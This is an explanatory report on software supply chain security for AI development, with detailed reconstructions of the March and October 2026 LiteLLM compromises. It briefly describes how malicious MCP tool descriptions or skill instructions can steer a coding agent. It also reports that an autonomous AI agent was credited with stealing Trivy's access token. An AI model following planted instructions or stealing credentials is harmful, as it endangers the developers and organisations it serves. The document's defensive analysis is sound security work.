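# AI Development Infrastructure and Software Supply Chains: The Case for a Combined Threat Model and Incident Response Playbook

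## How packages, models, keys and agent tools reach a developer's machine

Developers build AI systems mostly from parts that other people made: open-source code, trained models, paid access to models on someone else's servers, and programs that let a model act on a computer. The software supply chain is the sequence of people, services and machines that these parts pass through on their way into a product. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a part before it reaches its user. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes these attacks from vulnerabilities, which are mostly accidental flaws discovered after the software has shipped.

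In AI development, code packages, model files, API keys and agents often sit on one laptop under one user account, so a compromise of any one can spread to the others.

### One working day

Consider a developer at a company that sells a customer-support tool based on a language model. She installs a Python package with one command, and pip, Python's standard installer, fetches it from PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, along with every other package it needs. By default, pip may also run arbitrary code that comes with these packages, as pip's *Secure installs* warns. This happens when a package arrives as source code and pip has to build it.

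Code can also run later, even if she never uses the package. A package can install a startup file, and Python runs the code lines in such files every time it starts, according to the documentation of its *site* module. Python's maintainers plan to phase out code in the older kind of startup file over three years, but the newer kind also runs at every start.

Any code that runs this way runs under the developer's account and can read whatever she can. On an AI developer's laptop, that usually includes the keys that log her in to servers, a token for the company's source code on GitHub, credentials for its cloud account, and API keys for model providers, often stored in plain text files.

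A developer downloads a model from Hugging Face. Most of the download is weights, the numbers produced by training, which do nothing by themselves. But some model formats can run code when a program loads them. Her Hugging Face token is on the same disk. If the token has write access, anyone who copies it can change the models her company publishes there.

In the afternoon she tests the product. It sends its requests to the company's AI gateway, a program that passes them on to whichever provider hosts the model. The gateway runs on a shared server and stores the company's keys to every provider, so her laptop needs only a key to the gateway.

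Later she asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands in her terminal and installs a missing package. Everything that could happen in the morning can happen again, but this time no person picked the package. When she sends the finished change to GitHub, an automated pipeline installs the same packages on another machine, which holds the credentials to release the product to customers.

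The blast radius of a compromise is everything an attacker can reach from the compromised point. For this laptop, it covers the source code, the cloud account, the model accounts and, through the pipeline, the customers.

### Packages, versions and tags

A package registry is a public service from which developers' tools download code automatically. PyPI serves Python and npm serves JavaScript, and anyone with an account can publish on either. Most packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs one package receives many. Simon Willison, who writes the Python tools Datasette and LLM, produced a 519-line file listing those two programs and all their dependencies, InfoQ (2026) reported. Log4j, a Java logging library in which researchers found a serious flaw in 2021, was as many as twelve layers deep in some programs' dependencies, according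 to Chaudhuri and colleagues, and each package in between could need an update before the fix reached the program.

If a developer gives pip only a package's name, it normally installs the newest compatible release, even if that release is malicious and only an hour old. The exposure window is the time between the publication of a malicious artefact (a package, container image, dataset or model) and its removal from the channel that served it. Developers can avoid most exposure windows by pinning, which means specifying one exact version of each package, usually in a lock file that also covers indirect dependencies.

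A version number doesn't guarantee what a file contains, so the lock file also records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single byte. In hash-checking mode, pip stops the whole installation if any dependency, even an indirect one, lacks a hash. The maintainers of MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, give users instructions for this mode. The hash has to come from the developer's own records, because a registry that serves a bad file can also serve a matching hash.

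Other labels can be moved to point to different code. Programmers mark a point in a project's history with a tag, such as "v3", and many tools fetch whatever the tag points to at the time. An attacker who gets into the repository can move the tag, so GitHub recommends that automated workflows refer to the full hash of a commit, a fixed snapshot of the code. However, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for spotting vulnerable components, raises no alerts for workflow components pinned this way. GitHub (2025) has also introduced immutable releases, whose tag and files nobody can change afterwards. According to Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions*, they have been generally available since 28 October 2025. On model hubs, too, requesting a model by name alone fetches whatever version is current.

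Registries and installers changed several defaults in 2025 and 2026. pnpm, a rival to npm's own installer, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, according to the technical blogger Robert, who took the date from registry timestamps. The npm installer did the same in July 2026 with version 12. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), version 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the developer allows them. Previously, a Git dependency could substitute its own program for Git and so run code even when the developer had turned install scripts off.

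Some package installers can also now delay installing new releases. Since April 2026 pnpm has by default ignored releases less than 24 hours old. Early in the year pip (2026) added an option to skip anything published after a given date, and version 26.1 lets users set the cutoff as a number of days. Waiting helps only if someone else finds the malicious release before the delay ends. In July PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in Willison (2026). Before then, an attacker with a project's stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and people who had pinned the version number without a hash might have received it.

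These measures mostly concern the moment of installation. Malicious code inside the package proper still runs when the developer's program loads it.

### Build pipelines and the right to publish

A build pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), automatically tests, builds and releases software. GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, runs workflows made up largely of ready-made steps called actions, many of them written by outside authors. GitHub warns that a single compromised action would have access to all the repository's secrets and might be able to change its code. Jobs in the same workflow can also interfere with one another, for instance by writing files that a later job will read.

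Those secrets often include a publishing credential, a token or identity that allows its holder to release a new version of a package, image or model. Attackers value it more than most other things on the machine because it lets them use one victim to distribute malware to many others. Traditionally, it is a token that the maintainer creates once and stores in the pipeline. Such a token can leak into logs, often grants more access than publishing requires, and works until someone revokes it.

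Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a short-lived identity. The maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build platform issues it a signed identity token using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. The registry checks the signature, confirms that the repository and workflow match the ones the maintainer named, and returns a publishing token. On PyPI that token expires within 15 minutes, so a thief who finds it on the machine a day later can't use it.

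With trusted publishing, security depends on the pipeline. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weakness in the workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential, and advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as they would a token. Publishers are registered to the project, so removing a departing maintainer's account does not remove the publishers they set up.

Staged publishing on npm lets maintainers put a human back into the release process. The workflow uploads a release to a holding area, and a maintainer must approve it with a second authentication factor before anyone else can install it. Trusted publishers set up since 3 September 2026 can stage releases by default but need an extra permission to publish directly. GitHub, which owns npm, also announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) that tokens exempt from two-factor authentication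 would lose direct publishing around January 2027.

### What signatures and provenance prove

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved a particular file. Signers used to have to keep that key safe for years. Sigstore, a public signing service, lets a pipeline use a new key pair for each release instead. The pipeline creates the pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with its OIDC token. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the key to the pipeline's identity. The pipeline signs the file and can then discard the private key. Public logs record the certificates and signatures, so a project can look for any it never requested.

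A provenance attestation uses this machinery to sign a fuller statement of which source and pipeline produced the artefact. It complements a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components but not how they were assembled. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public scheme that grades provenance. At level 1 of its *Build* track, the provenance need only exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign it, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which guards against tampering during the build.

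| Mechanism | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | The file is identical to the one the developer recorded | Whether that file was safe |
| Signature | Someone with access to this key or identity signed this file | Whether that person is honest, or the rightful owner |
| Trusted publishing | The upload used an identity from the registered workflow | What code ran inside the workflow |
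| Provenance attestation | This source and this pipeline are on record as the file's origin, and the file has not changed since signing | Whether the source or the build was malicious |

The registries acknowledge the last row in their documentation. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* page for attestations states that an attestation establishes where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it". npm's *Generating provenance statements* contains the same warning.

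In 2026, an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's (2026) reconstruction, the attacker planted code in a cache that the project's genuine release workflow later loaded. This let the attacker extract the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and use it to publish 84 malicious packages, whose provenance named the correct repository and workflow. The attack contradicts npm's documentation for trusted publishing, which describes its short-lived tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused", so PyPI's more cautious wording is the better guide. The sample workflow in npm's documentation turns off caching for release builds, which would have blocked this attacker's route.

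Provenance helps against a more common kind of theft, in which someone steals a token and publishes from their own machine. The release then lacks an attestation or carries one from an unfamiliar source. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that a lock file that records attestations lets users notice this, but only if they check and the project has issued attestations before. In the sample output in npm's documentation, all 1,267 of a project's packages have verified registry signatures, and 74 have verified attestations.

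### Models, gateways and keys

A model hub is a public service that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The main one is Hugging Face. A hub is roughly to models what a registry is to code, and the same questions about origin and tampering apply. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their work, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing the keys is tedious.

An AI gateway routes an organisation's requests to many AI providers and stores the keys for them. LiteLLM, an open-source example, is available as a server and as a Python library, so it can also reach a laptop as an ordinary package. With a gateway, developers don't each need a key to every provider, and the company can set budgets in one place. But a thief could also steal all the keys from that one place. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab,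 adds that malicious code in a popular gateway library would be in the path of every request.

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. Whoever holds the key can generally use it. Unless the customer has set further limits, the provider can tell a thief from the owner only by unusual behaviour. Using stolen credentials to run models at the victim's expense is called LLMjacking. People often confuse the two remedies, revocation and rotation. Revocation makes a credential stop working. Rotation issues a new one, and it is incomplete until someone revokes the old one, because both work in the meantime.

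### Agents and what extends them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a codebase, edit files and run commands, usually with the permissions of the person who started it. The agent may be an editor extension, which adds functions to the program where a developer writes code. Developers install extensions from a marketplace, and the extensions typically run with the developer's access.

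A skill is a package that teaches an agent to do a particular task. It typically contains written instructions and sometimes scripts. Both can do harm, because a script runs as code and the model may follow a malicious instruction as if the user had given it.

An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The server describes each tool in plain language, and the model reads the description as trusted context. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore steer the model through the description alone, which they regard as having no counterpart in traditional software. Many MCP servers also hold their own credentials, for a database or an email account.

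Agent platforms are services where people build and run agents, often with many users' connections in one place. Ordinary scanners work poorly on all this tooling. Yang and colleagues give three reasons: vulnerability databases lack entries for software this new, version-comparison tools fail on irregular version numbers, and the scanners look for classic web flaws when the serious risks are open access, leaked keys and manipulated agents.

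### Threat models, playbooks and the stages of response

A threat model sets out what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. For the developer above, it would list the provider keys, the source code and the right to publish. It would also list likely attackers, such as thieves who resell access to models, and the routes open to them, including the one from a poisoned package through a coding agent to the gateway. An incident response playbook sets out in advance the sequence of decisions and actions for a type of attack, and who is responsible for each. For example, it specifies who revokes the provider keys and who may take the gateway offline to do so.

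The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on incident response, Special Publication 800-61. The current edition is Revision 3, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which replaced a 2012 text. The older edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3 uses the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework instead:

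- Govern: set the strategy, policy and responsibilities for security risk.
- Identify: understand the current risks, and collect lessons for improvement.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident once someone has detected it.
- Recover: restore the systems and operations that it affected.

Govern, Identify and Protect correspond to the old preparation phase and are continuous. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The old post-incident review now runs continuously within Identify, because recovery now often takes weeks or months and teams should not wait until it ends to learn from the incident. NIST's definition of an incident includes events that "imminently" endanger a system, so a team can treat the theft of a key as an incident before anyone uses the key.

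Revision 3 leaves out most practical instructions because, Nelson and colleagues explain, techniques change too often for one static document. They recommend that organisations write procedures, possibly as playbooks, for their most common types of incident, which leaves open what counts as one type. A company may well have one procedure for vulnerable packages, another for leaked keys and a review process for new models, each run by a different team. The question is whether packages, models, keys and agent tools need one threat model and one playbook, or whether the separate ones are enough.

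Published advice on securing AI supply chains differs. Chaudhuri and colleagues think existing supply chain measures, especially provenance, can be extended to AI, which favours building on what a company already has. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), traditional measures alone are not enough, and the number of parties involved makes it hard to determine who is responsible when something fails. Yang and colleagues want a single framework but a different detection method for each layer of an AI system, so specialists would still work separately under a common plan. A company gains little from merging its threat models and response playbooks if attackers stay within one group of components, but if one theft leads from a build pipeline to a gateway and then to the provider keys, three teams may each see only part of the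 same incident.

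## From a security scanner to an AI gateway: the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In March 2026 a criminal group calling itself TeamPCP used credentials stolen through one open-source project to break into several others. The group started with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities, and reached LiteLLM five days later. Trivy was a useful first target because many companies run it inside their build pipelines, where it can read credentials unrelated to scanning.

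### An incomplete rotation at Aqua Security

In late February an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and says TeamPCP was not responsible, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) treats hackerbot-claw as part of TeamPCP's tooling.

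Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. During those days the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as Aqua issued them, according to GitHub's security advisory for the incident, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, TeamPCP used the surviving access to move 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the step that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. It also moved all seven tags of a companion step, setup-trivy, and triggered Trivy's release automation to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. Any pipeline that referred to these steps by one of the moved tags then ran the attackers' code, without any change by its owner. The code stole credentials before running the real scan, so the output looked normal.

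Aqua removed the malicious scanner after about three hours, but the altered trivy-action tags stayed up for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to push two more malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, a public service for container images. The images stayed up for about ten hours.

Pinning to a commit hash protected most users who did it, but older versions of trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by tag. A company that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before April 2025 could therefore still receive the malicious setup-trivy. According to GitHub's advisory, immutable releases protected the one tag the attackers did not alter. However, Aqua Security points out that GitHub's site also displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags, possibly because the attackers published immutable releases after moving the tags.

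### Which credential opened each step

| Date | Target | How the attackers got in | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Access that survived Aqua's rotation | Altered tags and a malicious scanner |
| 23 March | KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that checks infrastructure settings | Credentials stolen through Trivy | 35 altered tags and two malicious editor extensions |
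| 24 March | LiteLLM | A PyPI publishing token exposed through Trivy | Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 27 March | The Telnyx SDK, a Python package for telephone services | An API token, also exposed through Trivy | Malicious releases carrying a credential stealer |

The evidence mostly traces these compromises back to Trivy, although the dates suggest a chain in which each victim led to the next. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Checkmarx traced its breach to credentials from the Trivy attack, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same origin for the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases. Every organisation whose pipeline had run the malicious scanner was therefore a possible next target, whether or not it used LiteLLM or KICS.

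The campaign also reached npm through a self-spreading package that appeared on 20 March, and Microsoft (2026) reported that the campaign reached the command-line tool of the password manager Bitwarden in April. The best technical evidence that a single group was responsible is a shared encryption key. Snyk reported that researchers at the security company Wiz found the same public key in the Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM malware, so whoever held the matching private key could read what all three had stolen.

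### A file that runs whenever Python starts

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Thirteen minutes later the group uploaded 1.82.8, which contained the same code and a new file, litellm_init.pth.

Python runs any code lines in a .pth file every time it starts, though these files are normally used to tell Python about extra folders to search for code. Once pip had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, the next Python process of any kind launched the malware, including pip itself or a code editor's helper program. The user did not have to import LiteLLM or know it was installed. The only way to prevent this is to start Python with an option that skips this startup step altogether, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Python's developers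 had discussed the risk for years and accepted it because legitimate tools rely on the feature, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

Hash checking would not have caught the file either, because PyPI's own hash matched the malicious package.

A mistake in the hook exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch while he was testing an MCP plugin for Cursor, an AI code editor. The plugin had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency, and many others had also installed the package indirectly. The maintainers of DSPy, CrewAI, OpenHands and MLflow, all widely used to build AI agents or applications, moved that day to block the two versions.

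FutureSearch opened a public warning on GitHub at 11:48 UTC. The attackers, who by then also controlled the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive, closed it an hour later and flooded it with comments from hijacked accounts. Boost Security counted 334 comments, 293 of them stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" The attackers then used the chief executive's account to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Some held the production configurations of LiteLLM's business customers, so those customers had to replace credentials even if they had never installed the malicious versions.

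### What the malware collected

The malware took SSH keys, cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Kubernetes tokens (which control clusters of servers), database passwords, Docker and npm credentials, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied environment variables, which are settings that programs read at launch and often contain API keys. The Hacker News reported that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that these included the variables for OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

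The malware could also reach secrets stored outside the machine. If it found Amazon credentials, it used them to query Amazon's secret storage service. In a Kubernetes cluster, it read every secret it could and tried to install itself on each server. It encrypted what it collected and sent it to a lookalike of LiteLLM's web address that the attackers had registered the day before. On many machines it also left a backdoor that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes, so uninstalling LiteLLM did not end the attackers' access.

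### LiteLLM's pipeline and its first repairs

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave the company's own explanation. Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three contributing factors:

- Every step of the build ran on the service CircleCI in one shared environment, so a compromised step could reach credentials meant for another.
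- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries were long-lived secrets stored in that environment.
- The pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version.

Boost Security examined the build logs and found that the security-scanning job could access more than 230 secrets, almost none of which a scan needs. They included the publishing credentials, cloud keys, production database addresses and API keys for the AI providers that LiteLLM connects to.

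According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its official Docker image pins its dependencies and does not use the compromised PyPI packages, so customers running that image were not affected. The image is a standard way to run the gateway as a shared server, so pinning probably protected many of the machines that held the most provider keys. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner that checked the software it shipped.

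LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' accounts, rotated or deleted the affected keys and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also paused releases and deleted roughly 6,000 old code branches. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline with isolated environments. It planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing separately, so that a compromised scanner could not reach the publishing credentials. LiteLLM also adopted trusted publishing and began signing its container images. These changes address the three factors fairly directly, but security still depends heavily on the GitHub accounts that control the pipeline. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October by a different route.

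### How long the packages were live, and how the token leaked

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, nearly three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's figure is much more believable. If the packages had gone offline after 40 minutes, they would have been gone by about 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch opened its warning. The download numbers also support PyPI's figure. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions and puts LiteLLM's normal rate at around 1,700 installs a minute. Over 40 minutes, the downloads would come to almost 3,000 a minute, well above normal. Over two and a half hours, they come to about 780 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The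 threat intelligence company CloudSEK (2026) and others have repeated the 40-minute figure, and anyone who used it to decide which builds to check could have missed most of the affected ones. LiteLLM's own advice to suspect any installation that day up to 16:00 UTC is safer.

It is less clear how the publishing token leaked. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised Trivy ran in their CircleCI pipeline and read the token there. Boost Security checked the logs and found that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. It also found that LiteLLM did not use trivy-action, which rules out the altered tags. Boost still thinks Trivy is a plausible source, but that the malicious copy more likely came from a direct download or a Docker image, perhaps on a developer's machine.

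Boost's finding weakens LiteLLM's explanation without refuting it. According to GitHub's advisory, 0.69.4 was distributed for about three hours on the evening of 19 March through channels that included the Linux packages CircleCI would have installed. A single run in those hours, outside Boost's sample, would have been enough for the theft. Snyk's version, in which the theft took place on 24 March in GitHub Actions, is harder to accept, because Aqua had withdrawn the malicious scanner by then and both LiteLLM and Boost place the pipeline on CircleCI.

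CloudSEK and LiteLLM also gave different accounts of the upload. CloudSEK wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build published the releases, while LiteLLM says that the attacker bypassed the build and uploaded them directly to PyPI. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that these were "different stages of the same attack chain", but the two accounts describe different ways of publishing the same releases. The releases had no matching tags on GitHub, which favours LiteLLM's account.

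### What the August figures measure

Two companies published estimates of the damage in August 2026. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files. Hudson Rock, which tracks data stolen by malware, matched 118,829 of the files to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, working from its own sources, reported more than 2,500 companies and about 434,000 exposed pipelines.

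CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and data thefts, and did not claim that each came from a separate pipeline or job. One company can account for thousands of files. A "high-confidence" match means that CloudSEK is fairly sure whose system a file came from, not that anyone used the credentials, so the 2,500 companies are not a count of victims in the usual sense. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether any of the named companies disputed their inclusion.

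Both companies presented the data under LiteLLM's name, but most of it probably came from Trivy. SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95 per cent) had data stolen before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions first appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, minutes after TeamPCP moved the Trivy tags. At most about 100 of the 2,188 organisations could have been exposed through LiteLLM alone. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, was therefore wrong to attribute all the stolen data to "one 40-minute window".

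The number of organisations could still be too low, because Hudson Rock matched only a little over a quarter of the files to a domain, and many of the others contain passwords and cloud keys with nothing to identify the owner. A match can also point to the wrong organisation. In one case, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. The number of secrets is also a poor guide to severity, since SOCRadar found 3,459 secrets in only six files in one record.

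The theft also went far beyond AI. In the records, SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, Amazon access keys from 321 and private keys from 481.

Confirmed harm is much narrower. Checkmarx lost control of its repositories. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it, and its case is the only one of the three that involved LiteLLM.

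More attacks may follow. Akamai (2026) reports that TeamPCP has partnered with the ransomware group Vect, and SOCRadar saw a broker advertising the stolen data on Telegram. Hudson Rock believes that the archive helps to explain recent ransomware attacks, although the files show only what the attackers probably held before those attacks. On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the credentials long after the theft. It told organisations to rotate every pipeline secret, publishing token and cloud credential that had been accessible during the exposure windows.

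## From an agent platform's leaked key to a signed malicious release: LiteLLM, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published malware again. In March, TeamPCP had used a stolen token to upload malicious versions straight to PyPI. This time the attacker ran LiteLLM's own rebuilt release process, which built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0.

Two days later, LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), which traced the attack to a key that the company had leaked in May and had meant to revoke.

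### A master key in a public repository

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to one of the company's own installations of LiteLLM Agent Platform, its open-source software for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

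Only revoking the key would have made the leak harmless. Overwriting a commit removes it from the branch people normally look at, but it doesn't delete existing copies, and the original can stay available on GitHub to anyone who has its hash. Jensen and Wang link to the old commit by its hash.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform, which LiteLLM still regarded as an experiment. The platform's agents wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before merging. This required a GitHub token, and one from a service account with permission to propose changes to a few repositories would have been enough. Instead, LiteLLM had given the platform a token from GitHub's command-line tool that belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation and carried that owner's full rights.

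Two-factor authentication didn't help. GitHub normally asks owners to authenticate again before sensitive operations, but it exempts command-line tokens because the user already passed the second factor when creating them. From 10 October the attacker could act as an owner in every LiteLLM repository. The tool involved probably wasn't on anyone's list of release systems, but it had more power over releases than the release system did.

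### Eleven days inside the organisation

The attacker first looked for more credentials by adding commits to branches of internal repositories. The commits triggered workflows that sent out whatever secrets the build pipeline could read. These secrets included the command-line tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, so the attacker could now act as three different people.

The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems from the pipeline. Jensen and Wang reviewed the activity in those systems and found that the attacker mainly wanted keys to AI model providers. After March, LiteLLM had listed reducing sensitive environment variables as one of the principles of its new pipeline, but in October the pipeline still had access to engineers' personal tokens.

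### Why the release controls failed

LiteLLM had done a lot to secure its releases since March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, lists a private release repository, trusted publishing, Docker tags that nobody can change, signed images, and an approval account that worked only from one laptop in the office.

The attacker proposed a change to the release repository that would make its workflow fetch LiteLLM's source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. Branch protection, which blocks unapproved changes to a repository's main code, initially prevented the attacker from merging the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the protection and pushed the change directly, so the workflow began fetching code from the lookalike repository.

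LiteLLM had temporarily weakened its two-person approval that week so that it could ship more releases and backports (fixes applied to older versions). Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and the account on the office laptop approves it, but the temporary rule let any two engineers do this. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The pressure on the release team came partly from security work. On 6 October LiteLLM had finished a fix for a critical flaw in enterprise deployments, and it sent the fix to those customers through a temporary private registry before telling the public. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that staff had to build, test and publish every release twice during this embargo, just as the number of backports was rising. Release engineers spent most of three weeks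 on backports. The embargo ran a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to make sure every affected customer had upgraded. On the original schedule it would have ended around 20 October, the day before the attack.

The stricter rule might not have stopped the release. Jensen and Wang point out that an organisation owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the approval rule. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit log. That is plausible, but switching off branch protection must have been conspicuous too, and LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malicious packages were public. An alert sent outside GitHub whenever someone weakens the release repository's settings would have been more useful than another approval step, provided GitHub owners could not silence it.

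Trusted publishing worked as designed. The upload presumably came from the repository and workflow that LiteLLM had registered, and PyPI doesn't check where a workflow gets its source code. LiteLLM had removed the stored PyPI token, so attackers could no longer publish the way they had in March, but anyone who controlled the workflow still could.

Signing had the same weakness, because the pipeline signed whatever it built. In the spring, LiteLLM had also said it was adding SLSA build provenance so that users could verify that a release "came from us" and had not been silently modified after publication. The malicious version 1.107.0 met both conditions, because LiteLLM's pipeline built it and nobody modified it after publication.

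The build records for the container image contained one clue, because they listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A program that compared this name with the expected one would have rejected the image, but a person skimming the records could easily have missed the hyphen. Reading the code on GitHub would not have exposed the attack, because the public source for 1.107.0 was clean. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security compared that source with the PyPI package and found three files that existed only in the package, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026).

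### The exposure windows and the 49,000 downloads

| Channel | Malicious version available (UTC, 21 October) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

Several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM's staff learned of it more than an hour later, shortly before 13:00 UTC (6 a.m. on the US west coast). They had PyPI frozen by 13:23, but removing the Docker images took longer because they had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages, published *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) at 13:41, while Docker Hub was still serving the images.

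This incident was worse than March's in one respect, because the pipeline built the official Docker images from the attacker's source. In March the official image had been clean. The affected tags included "latest" and "main-stable", which are supposed to move to each new release, so immutable version tags did not protect servers that follow these moving tags. Those servers are often the shared gateways that store an organisation's provider keys. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

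Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious PyPI package. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 235,000 over a window of this length, which suggests that about a fifth of installations fetched the malicious version. In March, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned. The comparison is rough because traffic varies with the time of day, but it would fit a rise in pinning and delayed installation since the spring.

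The number of downloads is also not the number of victims, because one build pipeline can download the same package many times a day and security companies download suspicious releases to study them. Martin (2026) wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack was believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", which the download figure can't establish.

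Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have worked well here. GMO Flatt Security, which runs a service that holds back new PyPI releases for three days, reported no harm to the customers using it.

### What the malware took, and how soon the attacker used it

As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two startup files, one for the credential stealer and one for the backdoor. Anyone who ran Python or pip to check a suspect machine therefore ran the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files from the command shell first and then, preferably, rebuild the environment with version 1.106.2. It also warned that not finding the files did not mean a machine was safe.

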